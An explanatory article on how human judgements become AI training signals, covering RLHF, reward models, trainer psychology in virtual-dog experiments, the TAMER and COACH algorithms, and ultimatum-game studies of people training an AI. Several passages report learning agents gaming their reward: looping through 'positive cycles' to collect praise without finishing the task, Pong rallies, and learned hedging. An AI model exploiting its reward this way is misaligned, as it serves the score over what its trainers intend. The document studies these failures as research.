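# Human feedback as a training signal for AI, and the psychology of the people who give it

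## How does a human judgement become a training signal?

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give about how an AI system should behave, in a form that can change the system's behaviour. Chatbots, image generators and simulated robots have all learned from it. Engineers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want. A program can count its wins at chess, but nobody has a formula for a tactful letter or a good summary, although most people can recognise one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the whole approach to this gap between specifying a good output and recognising one.

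A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook now in its September 2026 version, shows how Llama 3.1 405B, after only this stage, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about a governor, a senator, a gambling law and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Engineers call this further training post-training, and most of the human judgement in today's chatbots enters at this stage.

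### The forms that feedback takes

In a demonstration, a person performs a task and the system learns to copy them. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to fly down a forest trail from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker, along with the direction the hiker was walking. For a language model, a demonstration is a written answer. Other methods use demonstrations to infer a goal. They look for a reward function (a rule that gives each action a number) under which the person's actions score highest.

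When a learner copies a demonstrator, its errors compound, because a small mistake leads to a situation the demonstrator never met, where the learner makes a larger one. Corrections are one remedy. In DAgger, a 2011 method that Zhang and colleagues review, the learner acts, the demonstrator supplies the right action for the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. Corrections to text can be comments in ordinary language. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person comments on a model's first answer and the model writes several revisions. The researchers then use an automatic score to pick the revision that best incorporates the comment, and train the model on the revisions picked this way.

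Judging an output takes less skill than producing one. An annotator (a person whom a company pays to produce training material) can rate a single output, say from 1 to 5, or compare two outputs and say which is better. Lambert reports that comparisons are the usual training material and that ratings mostly serve as side information. Annotators often compare outputs on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", though early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight degrees with no tie. Engineers then generally reduce the answer to a single bit, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

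In live reward and punishment, a trainer watches an agent act and approves or disapproves of each move as it happens. The trainers are mostly researchers or participants in experiments.

Users also give feedback, sometimes unintentionally. Chat services offer a thumbs up or down, and sometimes show two answers and ask the user to choose one. The image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures, and the company trains on their picks. Systems can also record ordinary behaviour, such as time spent on a page, a closed tab or a question typed twice. Lambert warns that developers may adopt such proxies without asking how they interact with the setting. A user may repeat a question because the answer was useless, or because it was good enough to refine.

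The last method uses written scoring guides, or rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, often with weights. A judge, now usually another model, checks the answer against the list. Experts can write rubrics, though developers often have a model draft them from a prompt and a reference answer.

Most paid ratings and comparisons come from crowd workers, who take short tasks on an online platform, or from contractors, who stay with a project for weeks. For medicine, law, mathematics or code, companies look for people with relevant training. Pay and working conditions vary a good deal, and they affect the labels.

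### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action or word, to collect more reward. This can take thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to review. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers instead collect a modest number of human comparisons, fit a reward model that predicts them, and train the policy on the reward model's scores.

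In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that this could work on hard tasks. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that could not be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per experiment. The acknowledgements name four contractors and thank others without saying how many.

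With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots that learned from the task's true reward. Results on the games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 of their own comparisons in under an hour.

Some of the side results show that annotators put their own idea of progress, or the researchers', into the signal. On a task with a four-legged robot, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their choices taught it better than choices computed from the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, which also helped. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that these ideas of progress will improve training, though they did in these cases.

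The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only from the agent's clumsy early behaviour. As a result, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to long rallies. The standard remedy is to collect new comparisons as the agent improves.

OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT from the earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The training had three steps.

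1. The annotators wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the annotators ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings could yield anything from 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to them.
3. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards those that scored well.

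The third step included a brake. The policy earned

reward = r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, π₀ is the probability under the imitation model from step 1, and λ sets the strength of the brake. The further the policy drifts towards answers that the imitation model would hardly ever have given, the more it pays. The brake is there because a policy can otherwise push the score up in ways that no annotator would endorse.

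Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues caution that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, who were doing a paid job under instructions the researchers wrote. Those instructions put helpfulness to the user first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Later variants such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) leave out the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but they still rely on the same kind of human judgements.

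### How hard one label pulls

To learn from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Both projects used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores counts. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by reducing the loss

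loss = −log P(the answer the annotator chose over the other).

Suppose answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the annotator chooses A, and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the annotator chooses B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the label moves the scores, and its size equals the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator did not choose. The expected label, A, therefore pushes the difference up with a slope of 0.269, while the surprising label, B, pushes it down with a slope of 0.731, about 2.7 times as large. This ratio grows quickly with the score difference, reaching about 20 at a difference of 3.

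This is sensible when the surprise carries information. It also means that a wrong label does most damage where the reward model was rightly confident. Christiano and colleagues built in some protection by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, a label that contradicts a score difference of 6 pulls with a force of 0.998; under their assumption the force is about 0.04, because the model can put the label down to a slip. (Other versions multiply the score difference by a rationality parameter, β, for how reliably people pick the better option.)

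Random slips distort the fitted difference less than a consistent bias does, though. If a large group of annotators chooses A over B 73.1% of the time, the fitted difference is 1. If a tenth of them toss a coin instead, it falls to 0.89. If that tenth always pick the longer answer, which happens to be B, it falls to 0.65. Coin-tossers can't reverse the difference, however many there are, but people who always pick the longer answer reverse it once they make up about a third of the group.

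A reward model generalises, so errors in human judgement can affect more than the pairs on which they were made. If annotators favour the longer answer slightly too often across thousands of prompts, the reward model learns to score length itself more highly, while random errors in different directions largely cancel out. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and the policy may produce far more of it than the annotators ever saw. InstructGPT is a likely example. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, so annotators may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. They did not test this explanation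 with an experiment, but each step in it is plausible.

### Where people still judge

RLHF is now only part of post-training. Lambert now treats it as the main method in the second of three parts, after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, so it needs no annotator while training runs. AI feedback has also replaced some human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer with a model's. The reason is mostly price. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a comparison by a leading model at less than a cent.

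*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes how far companies have moved towards synthetic data, which models write from specifications and constitutions, but still describes human feedback as having "a central role in post-training". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Lambert describes pipelines that send hard items to people and the rest to a model, and names NVIDIA's Nemotron models as examples of training with both sources. Companies also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. The leading laboratories do not publish how much human judgement they use relative to other sources, so any claim about its share in the newest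 models is partly guesswork.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, and that AI feedback is the reverse. The first half fits poorly with his own list of biases in human comparisons, which includes giving too much weight to an answer's opening words and favouring agreement and flattery. If those biases are common, human data has less of an advantage over cheap AI labels than the rule suggests.

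The substitutes also depend on human judgement. In Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that made AI feedback popular, a model compares two answers using principles that people wrote. Someone also has to decide which criteria go into a rubric and how much each one counts. One of Lambert's example rubrics grades answers to a museum curator's request for five mysterious artefacts by ten criteria, five of them "hard rules". The first hard rule requires exactly five artefacts, which a program could count, while the fifth requires a sense of intrigue. Even a verifiable reward depends on someone deciding that a particular test defines success on a task. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* points out that human judgements also underlie work outside training, including safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

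All of these uses rest on assumptions about the people who give the feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out three assumptions behind the standard procedure. The first is that a person has a preference about the answer. The contractors of 2017 could say that they could not compare two clips, but an annotator using an eight-point scale with no tie option has to favour one answer, and an indifferent choice carries the same weight in the loss as a firm one. The second is that the task captures the preference despite any effects of the wording, interface and instructions. The third is that combining the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. For InstructGPT, most comparisons had only one annotator, so disagreement on those items could not be detected.

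Ghafouri and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold reasonably well where annotators understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views, and work with an interface that does not distort those views. They think that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions. They doubt the assumptions in value-laden and ambiguous cases, and they extend these doubts to constitutional AI and model evaluation, wherever developers treat a human judgement as the truth.

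## What do people mean when they reward or punish a learning machine?

Experiments since 2015 suggest that most people who reward or punish an agent move by move don't intend their approval as an incentive. RLHF turns approval into a score and trains a policy to maximize it. Treating move-by-move feedback the same way assumes that trainers do intend it as an incentive.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference between reward and information with a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences, which he doesn't like at first. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work. If the praise was only a reward, he now has no reason to write that way, but if he took it as information about good writing, he carries on. Ho and colleagues argue that feedback from another person works best as information, and that this explains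 why agents built to maximise reward often unlearned earlier lessons or picked up unintended behaviour when people trained them.

### Reward or message

Suppose that a trainer answers each step of a learner with a number f, from −1 for a strong punishment to +1 for a strong reward. A learner that treats these numbers as reward gives action a in situation s the value

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

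Here f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, and the later terms are the feedback the learner can collect afterwards if it acts to get as much as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. The learner picks the action with the highest Q.

On the message account, the learner is trying to work out the target policy π*, the behaviour that the trainer has in mind. In 2019 Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, wrote its belief as

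P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The learner starts with a probability for each behaviour the trainer might want. After each step, it multiplies each probability by how likely the trainer's feedback would be if that behaviour were the target. In Ho and colleagues' version, praise (+0.5) is 2.7 times as likely after a correct step as after a wrong one, and a treat (+1) is 7.4 times as likely. Silence is equally likely after either, so it leaves the learner's estimates unchanged. A second treat for the same step raises the learner's estimate of the probability that the step is right, but gives it no incentive to seek a third.

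The two learners often behave alike, as when the task is to press a lever once. They behave differently when a learner can return to where it started, as on this grid, where a dog should walk up the left side and along the top to the house without entering the garden.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | path | path | house |
| **Middle** | path | garden | garden |
| **Bottom** | start | garden | garden |

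Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The direct route (up, up, right, right) earns 4 points and ends the day. But after three steps the dog can instead turn down into the garden, go down again, and step left back on to its starting tile. If the trainer counts leaving the garden as correct, this loop earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 points. In a ten-step day, a dog that walks the loop once and then goes home earns 6 points instead of 4.

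Researchers call such a loop a positive cycle. If the length of a day is unlimited and γ is 0.9, circling forever is worth 4.09, compared with 3.44 for going straight in. At γ = 0.5 the figures are 1.62 and 1.88, so a dog that gives less weight to future rewards goes home. A trainer who treats feedback as an incentive can remove the cycle by doubling the punishments or by rewarding only arrival at the house. Neither change is needed if the trainer is using feedback to send messages, because a learner that interprets it as judgments of its actions will still find the right route.

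### Training virtual dogs

In 2015, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people would create positive cycles on this grid (*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*). They recruited 39 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, and asked them to help train a school of 24 dogs. Each dog took a single step, and together they covered every possible move. Participants responded to each step on a sliding scale that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to "a few delicious treats".

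Participants gave the garden loop an average of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave it a net reward. About nine in ten also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. For most of them, this rules out the explanation that they thought dogs live in the moment and so could not be tempted into the garden by later praise.

Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by the similarity of their responses and found two clusters of 17 people each and a mixed cluster of five. People in one large cluster rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the message account predicts. People in the other rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. The researchers call this state training. It creates an even easier cycle, since the dog can earn rewards by pacing up and down the path. Twelve of these 17 people had mentioned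 the house when they described the task beforehand, so few of them can have misunderstood the goal. Only one participant, in the mixed cluster, gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

Nearly half the participants fitted neither account as the researchers had defined it. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or commenting on kinds of tile instead of individual moves. In either case they would still be using feedback to communicate, but a learner that took each reward as proof of a correct step would misinterpret it.

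In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight game days. The researchers had fixed the dog's steps in advance, so feedback had no effect on it, but the participants believed that it was responding to them. The dog blundered about for two days, improved until the fifth, walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and took the garden loop on the eighth. Twenty-four participants still gave the loop a net reward, and the mean across the whole group was +0.67. Rewards for correct steps shrank between the third and eighth days but stayed positive. Participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated closely with its true ability, at 0.93 on average.

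In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues tested several ways these results could mislead. One possible problem was that the scale mixed physical rewards and punishments with verbal ones. They gave 40 people a purely physical scale, from a shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. A positive cycle appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group.

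To test whether trainers would remove the cycle if the dog behaved well for longer, another 41 participants trained a dog that walked perfectly for seven days in a row before it took the loop. By then the loop earned an average of only +0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence in the series for the incentive account, since a trainer who wanted to close a loophole would produce the same result. Ho and colleagues reply that other cycles may have remained, and that people who wanted to close this one could have done so within a day or two. People also continued to reward the ordinary correct steps.

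### When the learner exploits the loop

Those dogs could not learn, but in three more experiments, with 180 participants each, the learners were real algorithms. Four versions maximised reward and two treated feedback as a message. Participants knew only that they had ten game days to train a virtual dog or, in the last experiment, a four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the white carpet. They expected a bonus that depended on how well the learner did on its own afterwards.

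All the algorithms learned to stay on the path. Those that treated feedback as a message also learned to finish the task, while the reward-maximising ones often moved in loops that earned rewards and never entered the house. In the first of these experiments, the algorithms that could plan ahead on a map of the grid did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops. Participants did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps, and in that experiment they gave the planners slightly more. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house, and punished steps into the garden or back along the path, successfully taught the task to all six algorithms.

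These results don't settle what the participants intended. Some may have meant their rewards as incentives and designed them badly. Ho and colleagues note that positive cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, and a participant who watched a dog pace up and down may not have worked out why. It is clearer that, whatever people intend, their feedback suits a learner that interprets it as a message much better than one that treats it as reward to maximize.

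The message may also depend on the reward being pleasant. Ho and colleagues point out that if treats and shocks were arbitrary signals, people could just as easily use a shock to mean "correct", which hardly anyone would do. The researchers didn't present any learner in these experiments as a robot or an AI system, so extending the findings from dogs and children to machines is an inference.

Research on how people treat one another makes the inference more plausible. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates. Ho and colleagues also describe older studies by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, in which learners who thought the teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good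 one.

### Does feedback depend on what the learner usually does?

Praise from someone who knows the learner's ability means something different from praise from a stranger, so an algorithm's designer has to decide whether the same action should always earn the same feedback.

TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, learns to predict the feedback a trainer will give for each action in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. It considers only the feedback for the next action, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the long-term consequences into account. Because it ignores future praise, it has no incentive to enter a positive cycle, in which a learner repeats a loop of actions to keep collecting praise. But TAMER doesn't account for trainers whose standards rise as the learner improves.

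The shrinking rewards in the dog experiments may reflect rising standards, but tired trainers would produce the same pattern. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) separated the two explanations in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them what that looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to +50. By then all the participants had trained for the same time, so fatigue could not explain a difference.

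People praised a dog's step if they saw it as progress and disapproved of the same step if they did not. Their mean feedback was +9.8 when the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

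Q is now the long-run value of taking action a and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of the learner's usual behaviour from the same situation. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the learner normally does. Suppose the route through the forbidden cells is worth 2, the detour 5 and the shortest safe route 8 (invented values). The account then makes these predictions for the detour.

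| The dog's usual route | Value of usual route | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through forbidden cells | 2 | +3 | +9.8 |
| Detour | 5 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route | 8 | −3 | −10.8 |

The prediction is right for the bad dog and has the right sign for the good one. It fails for the alright dog, which did what it always did and should have received neutral feedback, but received clear disapproval. Perhaps its trainers were disappointed that two rounds of feedback had made no difference. The difference between the alright and good dogs was not statistically reliable, so their order is only weak evidence. Still, the experiment supports the claim that feedback depends on the learner's habits much more strongly than the claim that feedback equals the advantage.

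The advantage explains why praise should fade as the learner improves. If a learner takes the shortest safe route half the time and the forbidden one otherwise, its behaviour is worth 5 on average, and the shortest safe route has an advantage of 3. If it takes the shortest safe route nine times in ten, the advantage falls to 0.6. If it always takes that route, the advantage is zero and praise is no longer warranted.

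### What the algorithms do with fading praise

COACH uses each signal to adjust the policy directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, α for the size of the adjustment, and ∇π(s, a) for the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. Positive feedback strengthens the action, negative feedback weakens it, and silence leaves it alone. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that frequent actions collect feedback more often.

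When a trainer's praise fades, TAMER can cause a robot to abandon a correct behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. Suppose TAMER had predicted feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for driving. A single reward of 1 is lower than predicted, so the prediction for staying might drop to 2.5, below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

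COACH also learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed to learn the two that combined several lessons. But the trainer was a co-author who used the strategies COACH was designed to exploit. The experiment therefore shows that COACH can work with a skilled trainer, but not how well it would work with someone who had never heard of it.

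Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found a problem in the algorithm itself. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, they considered trainers who give the immediate reward for each step, mark each action right or wrong, or give the advantage. COACH leaves out the discount rate, γ, so it weighs distant rewards as heavily as immediate ones. In their example, going left brings a reward of about 4 at first and about 14 in total, while going right brings 10 immediately. A learner with γ below 0.6 should go right, but COACH goes left. Shah and colleagues conclude that COACH can settle on a poor policy under immediate rewards and right-or-wrong marks. They extend this conclusion to advantage feedback in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they accept the original argument that COACH should converge with that feedback.

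Their variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback later in an episode, and they prove that it converges under all three schemes if the trainer is consistent. The proof for right-or-wrong marks assumes that the marks never stop. That assumption fails in a task like the dog's, where success ends both the episode and the praise, so looping can again bring more praise than finishing. The result for immediate rewards may matter less in practice because people don't usually give that kind of feedback, as Shah and colleagues note from the 2019 experiments.

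TAMER and COACH both apply feedback to the learner's past actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people also use reward to guide future actions. A trainer might encourage a step just before the learner takes it, and an algorithm that applies feedback only to past actions would then reinforce whatever the learner did before the encouragement.

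All of these accounts assume that the trainer means something by the signal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews newer sources of feedback for which this is less clear. Besides button presses, researchers have used facial expressions, tone of voice and electrical activity in the brain. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response within about half a second, and an algorithm can use it as a punishment. The person hasn't chosen to send this signal and may not know it occurred, so there may be no teaching strategy for the algorithm to interpret.

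## Do people act differently when they know a machine is learning from them?

Trainers who press a reward button know they are teaching, but many systems learn from choices people make for their own reasons, such as what they watch, buy or agree to. Developers who train on those choices usually assume people would have made the same ones even if no system were learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this assumption with a bargaining game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Participants chose differently when they believed an AI would learn from them, and they gave up money to do so, though it is less clear why.

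### Paying to teach a machine

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and the players receive those amounts only if a responder accepts. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, a responder who rejects the offer gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

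If an AI proposer is learning from the answers, a rejection may also teach it that low offers fail. The responder gives up the offered amount, and whoever plays with the AI later benefits.

Treiman and colleagues recruited participants for their first experiment through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed the choices of 213. Each person played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with an AI as proposer and 12 with another participant. The offers ran from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 people that their answers would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. This group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" on every round. The other 103 also knew about the follow-up session but were told nothing about training.

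The people who believed they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did, but treated fair offers about the same. Rejecting offers cost them very little, because the researchers paid a bonus of 5% of what each participant had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost at most 15 cents. If every amount came up equally often, a person who rejected all the unfair offers gave up about five cents on average.

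Participants could also have rejected unfair offers to earn more later. Their bonus for the follow-up session was 15% of the money they received in it, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would have raised the bonus for that round from 30 to 75 cents. The second experiment tested this explanation on 335 people. One group trained an AI that they would meet themselves, another trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and a control group heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected unfair offers at about the same rate, and more often than the control group.

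The test results and group sizes imply the following standardised differences from the control group. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment and training group | People (training / control) | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
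| First: would meet the AI | 110 / 103 | 0.36 | no reliable difference |
| Second: would meet the AI | 127 / 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second: only others would meet it | 107 / 101 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The same condition produced a difference of 0.36 in one experiment and 0.62 in the next. Chance could explain the gap, but the true size of the effect is still quite uncertain. Treiman and colleagues think the difference on fair offers in the second experiment came from the $4 offers, which are borderline between fair and unfair.

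In both experiments, facing an AI rather than a person made little difference by itself to which offers participants accepted. Most earlier studies had found people more willing to accept unfair offers from a machine. Treiman and colleagues suspect their results differed because the anonymous silhouettes and online setting made the human partners less vivid. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) also found only a slight difference, in the opposite direction from those earlier studies. People's minimum acceptable offer averaged 4.17 when an AI made the offer and 4.12 when a person did.

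### After the training stops

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People rejected unfair offers more often when they believed they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis.

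TRIADS, the university's data science institute, which funded the work, describes another version in which nobody in the study would meet the trained AI. The results were similar, which is hard to explain if participants rejected $2 so that the AI would treat other people fairly. They may have imagined users outside the study. Alternatively, the mention of training may have made fairness seem like the correct answer, regardless of who stood to gain.

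The researchers then invited participants back and told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time. Those who had trained an AI in the first session kept playing as they had then. That session had lasted only about five minutes and had taken place two or three days earlier, according to a newspaper report that GovTech reprinted as *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new behaviour had become a habit.

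Five minutes is very little time to form a habit, though. Some people may have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent. Others may not have had a firm view of what a decent offer was until the first session, or may have doubted that the training had ended. Whatever the reason, a developer who suspects that training has changed people's choices cannot reliably measure their ordinary behaviour by asking the same people again a few days later.

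### When fairness costs the trainer twice

For participants who expected to face the AI proposer, rejecting low offers was both fair and potentially profitable. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated these two motives in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by making the AI the responder. In three experiments, participants responded to offers, and some of them trained an AI that would later respond to offers made by either themselves or other people.

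This reverses the incentive for people who will make proposals to the AI themselves. If the AI learns to accept $2 out of $10, they can keep $8. If it learns to refuse anything below $4, they can keep only $6. The participants still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more money both immediately and in the follow-up session.

Treiman and colleagues took this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The result is good evidence that people don't treat training mainly as an investment, but weaker evidence about how carefully they thought. One person can reflect for a long time and decide that an AI should refuse an insulting offer, while another can accept $2 without a thought because it is better than nothing. People's choices alone don't show whether they decided quickly or carefully. Researchers could learn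 more by measuring response times, or by comparing people who must hurry with people who must wait.

Kool had been cautious about participants' motives the year before. He and his colleagues had not asked them for their reasons, and he told WashU that participants "could just be taking the easy way out".

### What a system would get wrong

Suppose a company wants an AI proposer that earns as much as possible, and trains it on people who know it is learning. The acceptance rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the first experiment, in which only the answers to unfair offers changed. The proposer's average earnings are the amount it keeps multiplied by the chance the responder accepts.

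| Offer out of $10 | Accept normally | Accept while training | True average take | Average take predicted from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 20% | $2.70 | $1.80 |
| $2 | 55% | 40% | $4.40 | $3.20 |
| $3 | 75% | 60% | $5.25 | $4.20 |
| $4 | 85% | 85% | $5.10 | $5.10 |
| $5 | 98% | 98% | $4.90 | $4.90 |

With people who are not training anything, offering $3 earns the most. The system will offer $4 because its training data understate the share of people who accept $3 by 15 percentage points. It therefore earns 15 cents less per round than it could, and responders earn more, so participants who wanted to make the system fairer would have succeeded.

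The same data would hurt them in a different product, such as an assistant that answers offers for its owner and accepts whatever the owner would probably accept. If it were fitted to the changed choices, the assistant would turn down every $2 offer, although people normally accept 55% of such offers. In the Bradley–Terry model, with the score for receiving nothing set at zero, the score of a $2 offer falls from +0.20 to −0.41. Collecting more answers under the same conditions would not correct this error.

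A developer who knew the size of the shift could correct for it. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023), a mathematical study of machines that try to nudge people towards fairness, assumes that people's lowest acceptable offer changes by a fixed proportion when they know their partner is artificial. If training had a similar effect and raised everyone's minimum from $3 to $4, the developer could multiply each observed minimum by three quarters. But the model does not specify whether the minimum rises or falls, and the two 2023 experiments give only a rough idea of how far training moves it.

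### Teaching, or being watched?

Only the training group saw the webcam picture, so they may have acted more fairly because they felt watched rather than because they were teaching an AI. In a later experiment the researchers removed the picture, and GovTech reports that participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer.

The picture therefore does not explain the whole effect. Being watched still could, since people who are told that an AI will learn from each answer also learn that their answers are being recorded. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A better control group would be told that researchers would study its answers one by one, with no mention of training.

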